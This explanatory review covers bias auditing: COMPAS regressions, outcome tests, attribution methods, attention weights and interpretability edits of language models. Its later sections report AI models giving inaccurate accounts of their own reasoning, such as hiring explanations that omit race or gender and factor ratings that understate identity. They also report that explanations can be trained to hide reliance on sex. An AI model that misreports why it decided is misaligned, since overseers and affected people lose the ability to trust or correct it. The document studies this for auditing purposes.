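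A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds by 1.61. The 45% is the relative increase in probability, from 17.9% to 25.9%, for the regression's reference case. That case is a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not arrested again. If he had ten prior offences, the probability would rise from 76% to 84%, a relative increase of 10%.

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and ProPublica reported, "Race is not one of the questions." The race coefficient therefore can't be a weight inside COMPAS. It has to come from inputs ProPublica didn't have, or from a poor match between ProPublica's regression and how COMPAS uses the inputs ProPublica did have.

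Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, make both criticisms. They reproduced the large race coefficient on slightly different data. They then tried to infer how COMPAS uses age from the lowest score at each age, assuming that the person with that score had no other factors raising it. The lowest score fell steeply with age among young adults and more gently among older ones. Since age is correlated with race, a regression that models age badly can attribute part of age's effect to race.

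ProPublica's published regression uses three age brackets, although Rudin and colleagues criticize it for using a linear term for age. Their objection still partly applies because, in their own reconstruction, the score falls by about 0.8 points between the ages of 25 and 45, which the regression treats as one bracket.

They subtracted the effect of age from the COMPAS score, then predicted the remainder with and without race. Including race reduced a linear model's typical error only from 0.572 to 0.562, and more flexible models gave similar results. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But a small gain in accuracy can accompany a sizeable group difference, as in the lending audit, where race and gender barely improved accuracy yet changed who got loans. If we treat race as a single yes-or-no feature, the drop in error from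 0.572 to 0.562 corresponds to a difference of at least 0.2 points between otherwise similar defendants. By their reconstruction, that equals the effect of nearly four years of age for someone under 33.

Such a difference could easily come from proxies. Rudin and colleagues had no data for the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, and they expected both sets to be highly correlated with race. One item is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. It is reasonable to question whether a bail score should count such answers, but we can't settle that by looking at a race coefficient.

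ProPublica controlled for later arrests to allow for different rates of reoffending, but as Jung and colleagues explain, comparing people by what they later did isn't the same as comparing people of equal risk. Suppose everyone in one group has a 60% risk of arrest, everyone in another has a 30% risk, and everyone's score equals their risk. Among people who are not arrested again, the scores are still 60% and 30%, so the regression would have a large group coefficient even though every score was correct.

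### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed a way to avoid choosing controls, which is to look at how decisions turn out. If a bank demands more of minority applicants, those it approves should repay more often than other borrowers. This is an *outcome test*, and the comparison of profits in the lending audit was a version of it.

Outcome tests go wrong when the groups have different spreads of risk. Jung and colleagues imagine white applicants who have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying and Black applicants who have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to both groups, but its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%. The test would wrongly suggest a stricter standard for Black applicants because the averages include many borrowers far above the cut-off, as the default rates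 in the lending audit did. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of decision rates. The test indicates that a lender discriminates against a group only if the lender approves that group's applicants less often than another group's and the applicants it approves repay more often. It requires only each group's approval and repayment rates, with no regression.

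Each comparison is unreliable alone, but they tend to fail in opposite situations. Suppose a bank uses one cut-off for everyone and one group has generally better risks. That group will be approved more often, and its borrowers will repay more often. So if a group is approved less often but repays more often, the bank can't be using a single cut-off. In Jung and colleagues' example, if the same share of each group were good risks, the approval rates would be equal and the combined test would rightly be inconclusive.

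The proof assumes that one group generally has better risks, meaning that the minority share of applicants with a given chance of repaying only rises, or only falls, as that chance increases. This assumption can fail if lenders find it much easier to tell good risks from bad ones in one group. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank applies a single cut-off of 50% to both groups. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and their repayment rates are 62% and 67%. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group.

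If a lender knows little about minority applicants because their credit records are thin, its estimates of their risk will cluster near the average. A lender that approves most people would then approve a larger share of minority applicants, and those approved would repay somewhat less often. The test could then wrongly indicate that the lender holds the majority to a stricter standard.

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on loans, law students' bar exams, COMPAS scores and police stops, and it held approximately in all four. They could only estimate the risks, and in the loan data they saw repayment only for people who had received loans. In simulations based on the same data, the combined test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination, while the outcome test alone often indicated discrimination against the group that was treated better. The combined test was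 inconclusive more often when the groups' average risks were further apart.

Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. Discrimination in searches means searching one group on weaker suspicion, so the signs are that police search that group more often and find contraband less often when they do. The test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker suspicion than Black people. Gaebler and Goel regard that as implausible given earlier research, though this is weaker evidence for their test than their proof and simulations are.

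The test covers only the decision to search people whom officers have already stopped, so it would miss bias in the stops. It also doesn't measure how large the discrimination is. It detects a double standard, but not whether the decision-maker used race. If a lender doesn't know applicants' sex but its model overestimates women's risk, it still holds women to a stricter standard. The test could detect this even though the model has no weight on sex.

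## Do high attributions to sensitive features go with measured unfairness?

A model with no weight on sex can treat women unfairly, and a large weight on sex can make predictions fairer. These cases show that high attributions and unfairness don't always go together, but not how often they diverge in practice. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) examined 175 articles that connect explanations of a model's output with fairness. Some of the articles treated a low attribution to a sensitive feature as a guarantee of equal decision rates. Deck and colleagues respond that a low attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates, because proxies can replace the feature and equal rates may require using it.

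They also complain that many articles never specify which kind of fairness they mean. This matters for attributions because good methods can detect unfairness if it means that a counterfactual swap changes the output, but the evidence that they can detect a group gap is much weaker.

### Finding biased predictions

The most thorough test so far concerns hate speech. A model that labels online comments as toxic or harmless may call a comment toxic just because it mentions Muslims. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) took comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish) from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

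The researchers tested five language models, all small compared with the leading chatbots. BERT and RoBERTa are encoder models, which read a whole text and turn it into numbers. The researchers trained these two on labelled comments. The other three, one version of Llama and two of Qwen, are decoder models, which write text one piece at a time. The researchers simply asked these three whether each comment was hateful.

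For each prediction, they replaced the identity words with words for the other groups, such as "Black" with "white", and recorded

unfairness = |probability of the predicted label − average probability of that label after the swaps|.

They then calculated attributions to the identity words with 16 variants of the usual methods and checked whether predictions with higher attributions also had higher unfairness.

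The two kinds of method that did best were occlusion and methods that measure how steeply the output changes with the word. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, each with its own slope, so the second kind has to combine many slopes into one attribution. Averaging them worked badly, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, slopes of 3 and −3 average to zero, even though the output is sensitive to both numbers. Methods that used the L2 norm worked much better. This is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, which is about 4.2 in the example.

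The clearest figures come from one of the Qwen models and 4,000 predictions on comments about race. Wang and colleagues flagged the half with the highest attributions by an L2 method. Swapping race changed the probability by 5.02 percentage points on average in the flagged half and by 0.09 in the rest. (Asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased worked much less well.)

Predictions varied a lot around these averages. The correlation between being flagged and unfairness was only 0.194, which suggests that a few flagged predictions changed a great deal and most changed little. Some of the difference may also come from how sure the model was. If it is 99.9% sure that a comment is harmless, its output will barely change after any swap, and its slopes may be tiny for the same reason.

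The benchmark also favours attributions because it is a swap test. Occlusion removes the identity word, a swap replaces it, and a slope shows the effect of altering it slightly. All three measure how the output responds to the same word, so some agreement is expected. Still, the result shows that a well-chosen attribution method can substitute for a swap. That could help where a swap would make the text nonsensical, as in a comment about the history of slavery.

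### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions could identify which of several versions of a classifier is least affected by swaps. They used seven versions of each encoder model and four of each decoder model, which differed in what the researchers had done to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average attribution on a sample of 200 or 500 comments, then compared that ranking with average unfairness on other comments. As a baseline, they also ranked the versions by running swaps on the first sample.

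Attributions sometimes did well, but no attribution method consistently matched the swaps, which ranked the four versions of the Qwen model perfectly. Attributions also often take more computing time than swaps, so there is little reason to use them for this purpose.

The swaps had an easier job, since they measured the same quantity on both samples. But attributions had found biased predictions within a model, so their failure between models needs an explanation. Made-up figures for two models show how both results can hold:

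| | Attribution to the identity word | Change after a swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, first comment | 0.2 | 2 |
| Model 1, second comment | 0.4 | 4 |
| Model 2, first comment | 0.6 | 1 |
| Model 2, second comment | 1.2 | 2 |

Within each model, the comment with twice the attribution changes twice as much. But Model 2 has three times the average attribution of Model 1 and half the unfairness, so comparing their attributions would wrongly make Model 1 look fairer. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because remedies for bias change how a model works, and its attributions change too. Comparing weights across different logistic regressions has a similar problem.

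### Swaps and group gaps

Wang and colleagues also measured gaps between groups in accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. Attributions ranked the models by these gaps no better than chance. Fairness measured directly on the first sample of comments did no better than chance either, so the gaps may have been too noisy to predict from a few hundred comments. The result doesn't prove that attributions contain no information about group gaps, but the study succeeded in finding biased predictions only when bias was measured by swaps.

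A remedy can improve one of the two kinds of fairness while worsening the other. One remedy is to train BERT on extra copies of comments with the group changed. For race, this cut the average change after a swap from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, which an auditor who used only swaps would have reported as a large improvement. But the gap in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments that the model misses) rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

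### Penalising attributions in training

A developer can also use attributions during training, by minimising

prediction error + α × average attribution to identity words,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. When Wang and colleagues did this, the gap in false negative rates shrank for race, gender and religion. The accuracy gap also shrank for gender, predictions about race became less sensitive to swaps, and all three group gaps shrank for religion. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, if at all.

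Penalising attributions can narrow group gaps even though attributions can't predict those gaps, because changing a model is a different task from ranking finished ones. The penalty makes a model depend less on identity words, which can mislead a hate-speech classifier. A developer still has to measure whether that narrows a particular gap, since the extra training copies also made BERT depend less on those words but widened two gaps.

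The researchers also chose α separately for each measure of fairness, balancing that measure against accuracy, so no single model had to do well on all of them. They think this tuning explains why their results were better than an earlier study's.

Low attributions after such training aren't enough to show that the bias is gone. When Wang and colleagues repeated their first test on BERT models trained with the penalty, occlusion and most of the L2 methods still detected biased predictions about as well as before, but some other methods did much worse.

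### An audit of changed decisions

Swapping the value of a protected input can change a probability without changing the decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested whether attributions could be used to find the decisions that protected inputs had changed. Barach used US census records and the COMPAS data rather than hiring records, and trained a logistic regression on each to stand in for hiring software. The census model used education, working hours, type of employer, sex, race and whether a person was 40 or over to predict who earned more than $50,000. A positive prediction counted as advancing to the next stage.

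For each of 14,653 people, Barach replaced sex, race and age group with the values for supposedly privileged groups and ran the model again. The decision changed for 8% of them. Barach then compared several ways of finding those people, using the AUC (0.5 is guessing):

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score after the swap | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
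| Share of total attribution belonging to protected inputs | 0.265 |

The attribution share did worse than guessing, and the loan formula shows how that can happen. Suppose applicants average $70,000 in income and 0.3 in debt ratio, and a minority applicant has those same figures. Income and debt get attributions of zero, so ethnicity has 100% of the total. But the score is only 2.0, and the lender would approve the applicant whether or not ethnicity counted. For a minority applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt ratio of 0.4, the attributions are 0.45 for ethnicity, 0.4 for income and 0.3 for debt. Ethnicity's share is only 39%, yet the lender refuses this applicant because of ethnicity. Only 12.8% of people advanced in Barach's test, so those near the cut-off probably had unusually good qualifications, which would have made the protected share small.

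Barach correctly concludes that attribution sizes can rank decisions in the wrong order if they ignore the cut-off, but the experiment tested only the share, not the raw size. In a logistic regression, the attributions to sex, race and age add up to the change in log-odds from the swap, if they and the swap use the same baseline. Their raw size might therefore have ranked the decisions much better than their share did.

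The 0.963 is not an independent success either, because the same swap defined which decisions had changed. Barach reports that the swap turned rejections into advances in 0.9% of decisions, and that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score would find 55% of these cases. But an auditor who has run the swap can list them all.

The other 7.1% changed from advances to rejections, which is odd if the replacement values were favourable. Age is the likely reason, because Barach treats people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, but in income data they tend to earn more than younger people.

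The attributions also didn't match the effect of the swap in Barach's worked example. A woman scored 28.1 and didn't advance, but would have scored 66.3 with the privileged values. The attributions to her sex, age and race add up to only 21.5 points of that 38-point difference. They came from a linear approximation of the model and may have used a different baseline.

The changed decisions account for only part of a group gap. When Barach reversed all of them, women's rate of advancing rose from 8% of men's rate to 45%, well below the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold. In the COMPAS data, the same step raised the ratio between Black and white defendants only from 64.5% to 70.3%. Barach attributes the remaining gaps to other inputs, such as education and working hours, that correlate with the protected ones.

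### Earlier evidence on group gaps

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-IF*, looked for a direct link between attributions and gaps in accuracy between groups in models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They used records of 43,005 stays at a Boston hospital. For each of five features (age, ethnicity, gender, marital status and type of insurance), they compared the average attribution with the lowest AUC among the groups the feature defines. Age had the highest attributions and the clearest gap, while ethnicity and gender had low attributions and smaller gaps.

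However, this pattern appeared with only two of the attribution methods tested and one of the three fairness measures. It also rests on just five features and has a simpler explanation. Groups with higher death rates had lower AUCs, with a correlation of −0.92. Age strongly predicts death, so it would get a high attribution even in a model that used it sensibly, and the oldest patients would still have a high death rate.

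A different warning sign is an input that matters much more, or much less, for one group than for everyone else. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, bright students study finance in the majority and mathematics in a minority. A model that looks for finance students works well for the majority but misses the best minority students. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) built a method that searches for such groups, including ones defined by several sensitive features at once. They applied it to four datasets with four measures of importance, including SHAP, LIME and regression coefficients, and found large differences in every dataset.

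In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences mattered much more to the model's predictions for a group made up largely of Black and Native American men, about 9% of the training data. The model was only about 1% less accurate for this group, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. But training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%. The feature's unusual importance was therefore a sign that the original model could be improved for this group, which the small gaps did not show.

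Chang and colleagues checked seven such groups from three datasets against standard measures of fairness. The groups' rates of positive predictions differed from the overall rate by 11 to 37 percentage points, but calibration error was higher than average in three groups and lower in four. Unusual importance therefore went with different rates of positive predictions, but not reliably with worse treatment. When they searched instead for groups with unusual false positive rates, they again found inputs of unusual importance, though the differences were smaller.

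These results don't show how much feature importance adds to an ordinary search for group gaps. A small group that is unusual in one way will often be unusual in others. Attributions also depend on both a group's inputs and how the model uses them. If a group is much older than average, age will get larger attributions for its members even in a model that treats age the same way for everyone. Chang and colleagues present their method as a guide for investigators, not as proof of bias.

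### What people do with attributions

Often a person sees the attributions and then makes the final decision. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this setting with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies, saw a model's recommendation for each, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. A third saw no explanation. For the others, LIME highlighted the words behind each recommendation. For half of these participants, the model used job-related words such as "faculty", and for the other half it used words associated with gender, such as "husband".

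The researchers chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendations. Eight of the 14 recommendations were right, and the six mistakes all followed stereotypes, labeling female professors as teachers or male teachers as professors. The two models therefore had identical gaps between men and women on these biographies. Yet participants rated the model with job-related words 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the one with gendered words 2.54.

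Those ratings weren't unreasonable, since the questions were mostly about the model's procedures and one model did use gendered words. Deck and colleagues note that attributions have more to do with fair procedures than with fair outcomes. But they add that a fair procedure should also be consistent, accurate and open to correction, and highlighted words can't show whether a rejected applicant has any way to appeal.

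The highlights didn't help people make better decisions. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not statistically significant. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary of the experiment, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject a recommendation when they saw gendered words instead of job-related ones. But suspicion didn't make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of recommendations and those who gave the highest rejected 31%, but the ratio of correct to mistaken rejections was about the same in both groups.

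The explanations did change the gap between groups. Without them, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to 10, while highlighting job-related words widened it. The gap narrowed because participants misjudged fewer women and more men, not because they became better at spotting mistakes. The design made this likely, since all the model's mistakes followed stereotypes. If the mistakes had gone against stereotypes, the same suspicion could have widened the gap.

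People who judge fairness by highlighted words are also easy to mislead. Deck and colleagues point out that a model's developers usually decide which explanations other people see. Developers can also make a model's attributions understate its reliance on a sensitive feature.

Bias is harder for people to spot when it works through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, with a women's college as a proxy for gender. Attributions helped people notice the bias when gender was an input, but not when the model used the university.

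In both cases, the attributions made people more likely to accept the model's biased predictions, whether or not they noticed the bias. Schoeffer and colleagues found the opposite for gendered words. The tasks may explain the difference, since the word "husband" is plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, but the loan profiles listed gender beside loan size, occupation and other inputs that look like good reasons for a prediction.

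Direct information about the bias helped more when the model used a proxy. After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women failed an 80% test. They also told some participants how strongly each university was associated with gender. People who received both facts were better at recognising the unfairness, and then predicted on-time repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants.

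## Can a neural network's weights or internal features show that it uses race or sex?

The loan formula has a single weight on ethnicity (A), but in a neural network thousands of weights can affect how the output depends on A. A network passes its inputs through *hidden units*. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function to it (the *activation function*). The result is multiplied by another weight and passed on. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

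Suppose a lender uses a tiny network with two hidden units, one for ethnicity and one for the debt ratio:

score = 10 × ReLU(0.1 × A) + 1 × ReLU(3 × debt ratio)

Belonging to the minority adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the score. Swapping the two weights on A's path changes the first term to 0.1 × ReLU(10 × A), which also adds 1. In general, multiplying every weight into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weight out of it by the same number leaves every score unchanged.

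But the first-layer weight on A has gone from a thirtieth of the debt ratio's weight to more than three times the debt ratio's weight. In the loan formula, the weight on income changed when the lender recorded income in different units. Here the weight changes even though the data stay the same, so first-layer weights can't show which input matters more.

### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

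Garson's algorithm, from 1991, calculates each input's share of the weights going into each hidden unit, ignoring their signs, and then adds up each input's shares. In the formula that *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) gives, the outgoing weights cancel, so a unit that hardly affects the output counts as much as any other. A modified version, which *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses, multiplies each share by the size of the unit's outgoing weight, but then rescaling a ReLU unit changes the result. In the lender's network, ethnicity gets 91% of the importance when its hidden unit's outgoing weight is 10 and 9% when that weight is 0.1.

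The ecologist Julian Olden's *connection weights* avoid this by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the products with their signs:

importance of A = sum over hidden units of (weight from A into the unit × weight out of the unit).

The result is 1 for ethnicity and 3 for the debt ratio, no matter how the lender scales the units. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested such methods on simulated data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports that connection weights have outperformed Garson's algorithm in various simulations. If the activation functions were straight lines, connection weights would equal the network's coefficients.

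Real activation functions bend, and connection weights ignore this. Let L equal 1 for applicants with low incomes and 0 for everyone else, and take the network

score = ReLU(A + L − 1) − ReLU(A − L).

| | Majority (A = 0) | Minority (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income (L = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Higher income (L = 0) | 0 | −1 |

The network penalises poor minority applicants and favours richer ones. The connection weight of ethnicity (A) is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, although swapping A changes every applicant's score. Garson's algorithm gives ethnicity half the importance, but it would also assign importance to ethnicity in a network where two paths from A always cancelled. When A is an input, a counterfactual swap is easier and more reliable than either method.

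### Attention weights

Many networks that process text also use *attention weights*. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers and combine the lists by taking weighted averages, with the attention weights as the weights. In each average, they are positive and add up to 1. The network computes new attention weights for every text, whereas the weights in the loan formula stay fixed after training.

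A high attention weight on "she" or "Mr." is sometimes evidence that a model uses sex. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained a model to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data to encourage the model to use gender. Gender words made up 6.5% of the text but received about half of the model's attention. A model trained without those words was 93.3% accurate, compared with 96.4% for the first model, so the first model did use them. Pruthi and colleagues also showed that a model can give gender words almost no attention and still depend on them.

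A model multiplies a word's attention weight by the word's value, so the weight alone doesn't measure how much the word contributes to the prediction. A word with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 contributes 1.

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention on each word with two other measures: the slope of the output with respect to that word, and how much the output changed when the word was removed. These two measures agreed fairly well with each other, but neither agreed consistently with attention. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights, and searched for very different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same. They often found such weights, and argued that attention therefore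 couldn't be the explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the rest of the model, which normally computes them, so it was possible that no trained model would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they succeeded in some cases, which suggests that attention is not always a faithful explanation. Their objection to the earlier experiment is good, but their results don't justify trusting attention without a test.

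Later studies mostly change the attention weights and observe the effect. Large models compute attention in many parallel parts, called heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed heads one at a time. Some heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads with lower average attention were essential for handling rare words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the 2019 dispute was mostly about models that classify text, and extends the question to models that write it.

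Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, applied the same idea to fairness. They built a model that assigns an attention weight to each column of a table, set one column's weight to zero, and recorded the change in the group gap. They found that a proxy sometimes contributed more to the gap than the sensitive feature. This can happen in one of their artificial datasets, where a second feature matches the sensitive one for 90% of people and is the only feature the outcome depends on.

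### Reading race from a model's activations

Language models often work with texts that never state a person's race or sex but imply it through a name, a college or a medical history. There is then no input called A to examine, so researchers look for race in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They may report any of these findings:

- A simple regression, called a *linear probe*, can predict race from the activations.
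- An internal feature associated with race is active.
- Changing that feature changes the model's decision.

Only a change in the decision when the feature is changed shows that the model uses the feature to decide. A probe may find a candidate's sex in the model's activations even if sex has no effect on whom the model recommends. For example, the model may represent sex so that it can write "he" or "she" in its reply.

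Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for all three in two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. They used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, here about 16,000. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. People or other models label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

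Feature labels can be wrong in a new setting. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active in hospital notes about replacing heart valves, so Ahsan and Wallace relabelled the features using medical text.

Researchers trained a probe on hospital discharge notes to predict whether patients were Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature alone reached an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller of two models and 0.72 in the larger (guessing would score 0.5). This feature was active on the words "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

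Next they artificially raised this feature's activation, a technique called *steering*, and asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature associated with white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

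Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the steering partly by how much it increased the "yes" answers, so the size of these effects under strong steering doesn't show how much the feature affects answers about an ordinary note. The feature was also active on fights with the police, so raising it may have directly added the idea of violence as well as the idea that the patient was Black.

### When removing a feature changes little

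Ahsan and Wallace then tried the reverse, setting the feature to zero. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%.

More realistic tasks gave a different result. The researchers took real patient notes and medical scenarios, stated that the patient was Black or white, and asked about a diagnosis or pain relief. This counterfactual swap changed the answers in all five combinations of task and model, so the models used race. On average, it raised or lowered the log-odds of "yes" by 0.15 to 0.51, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.16 to 1.67. Yet removing all the features that Ahsan and Wallace had identified with race, seven in one model and nine in the other, reduced the racial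 difference by only 0.05 and 0.03 in two of the tests and had no effect in the other three. Telling the models to make no assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five.

An auditor who had only removed the labelled features would have concluded that race hardly mattered. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical concepts. So if removing a feature changes nothing, the model may not use race, or it may carry the same information in other features, just as a lender's model can rely on a proxy after the lender drops ethnicity.

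### Finding the part of a model that affects decisions

Other researchers start from the decision and search for the activations that caused it. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small models invented university and job applications with names that suggested the applicant's race. They ran a model on two applicants and copied part of its activations from one run to the other. They searched for a part that, when copied, had the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names.

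In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, copying this part gave the same decision as swapping the name in 85% of new admissions cases and 84% of new hiring cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is direct evidence that the decisions depended on this part. But it was large (500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions), and the search for it was based on names, so it could include anything else those names suggest, such as social class.

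Nguyen and Tan then replaced this part with its average over applicants of all races. These were the model's admission rates, in per cent:

| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Race part averaged | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from about 12 points to 5, and the order of the groups reversed. A second measure, of how much decisions on applicants with the same qualifications vary with race, fell by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. But telling the model not to discriminate increased this measure and made the model reject many more applicants.

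Deleting the race part altogether, instead of averaging it, made the model reject every job applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions did the same. Such experiments need a control like this to tell whether a decision changed because the researcher removed race or because the deletion broke the model.

The race part found for admissions also helped in hiring, but it failed when the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list, where averaging cut the overall admission rate from 41% to 4%. For the second model, a small version of Meta's Llama, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

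### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with larger models. They asked several models whether to interview job candidates, using real résumés and changing only the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, interview rates differed little between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every model that showed a bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

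To test whether internal representations of race and gender caused these differences, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They first computed the average activations for texts about each group, in a separate set of artificial examples. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the space of activations. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

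new activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction.

For example, if texts about Black candidates average 3 along the direction and texts about white candidates average 1, every candidate's value is set to 2. The equivalent in the loan formula would be to set A to 0.5 for everyone.

The difference in interview rates was usually below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit reduced the models' general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, two models lost less than half a point and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

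In a further test, Karvonen and Marks used colleges instead of names. They added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. These colleges differ in more than race, so the swap alone couldn't show that race was the reason. But the same edit greatly reduced the gap between the two groups of candidates, and its directions had been derived from other texts that didn't rely on these colleges. Race is therefore a much more likely explanation than, say, prestige.

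These results are good evidence that the models used race and gender, but they don't show which group a different model would favour. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma model favoured white and Asian applicants. The edit equalises treatment only for résumés that are otherwise identical, so a gap between groups can remain. Outsiders testing a closed commercial model still have to use swaps, because the method requires access to the model's activations.

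### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it made a decision is simpler, but its explanation can leave out the influence of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025, changed its hiring decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar omission after steering. Their models stated that a patient was Black, because the prompt asked for the patient's race, but then attributed the risk of belligerence to stress or medication.

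Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested a more structured kind of self-report. Five Qwen and DeepSeek models answered 200 questions from each of four benchmarks and rated how much each factor in the question had mattered, from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered each factor three times and recorded how often the answer changed. They scored the ratings with

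1 − average of (rating − share of changed answers)²,

so a perfect report scores 1. The models averaged 0.965 on mathematics problems but only 0.709 on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A model that rated every factor 0.5 without looking at the question would score at least 0.75, because no rating could then be wrong by more than 0.5. On BBQ, the models' ratings were therefore less accurate than a constant answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the models often underrated factors related to identity.

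In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the mathematics part of an engineering interview, while John does well and gets the job. Asked who is good at mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John. It rated the candidates' gender at 0.0 and their behaviour at 1.0, but its answer changed when the researchers changed the gender and not when they changed the behaviour.

The rating was wrong about what affected the answer, but the case doesn't prove that the model was biased. The researchers altered identity by swapping attributes between the two people. If that swap makes the woman the one who did well, the correct answer changes, and a fair model should change its answer. It is stranger that the answer stayed the same when they swapped behaviour. Either the model ignored who had done well, which would be a serious fault, or the automatic replacement failed to change the relevant words.

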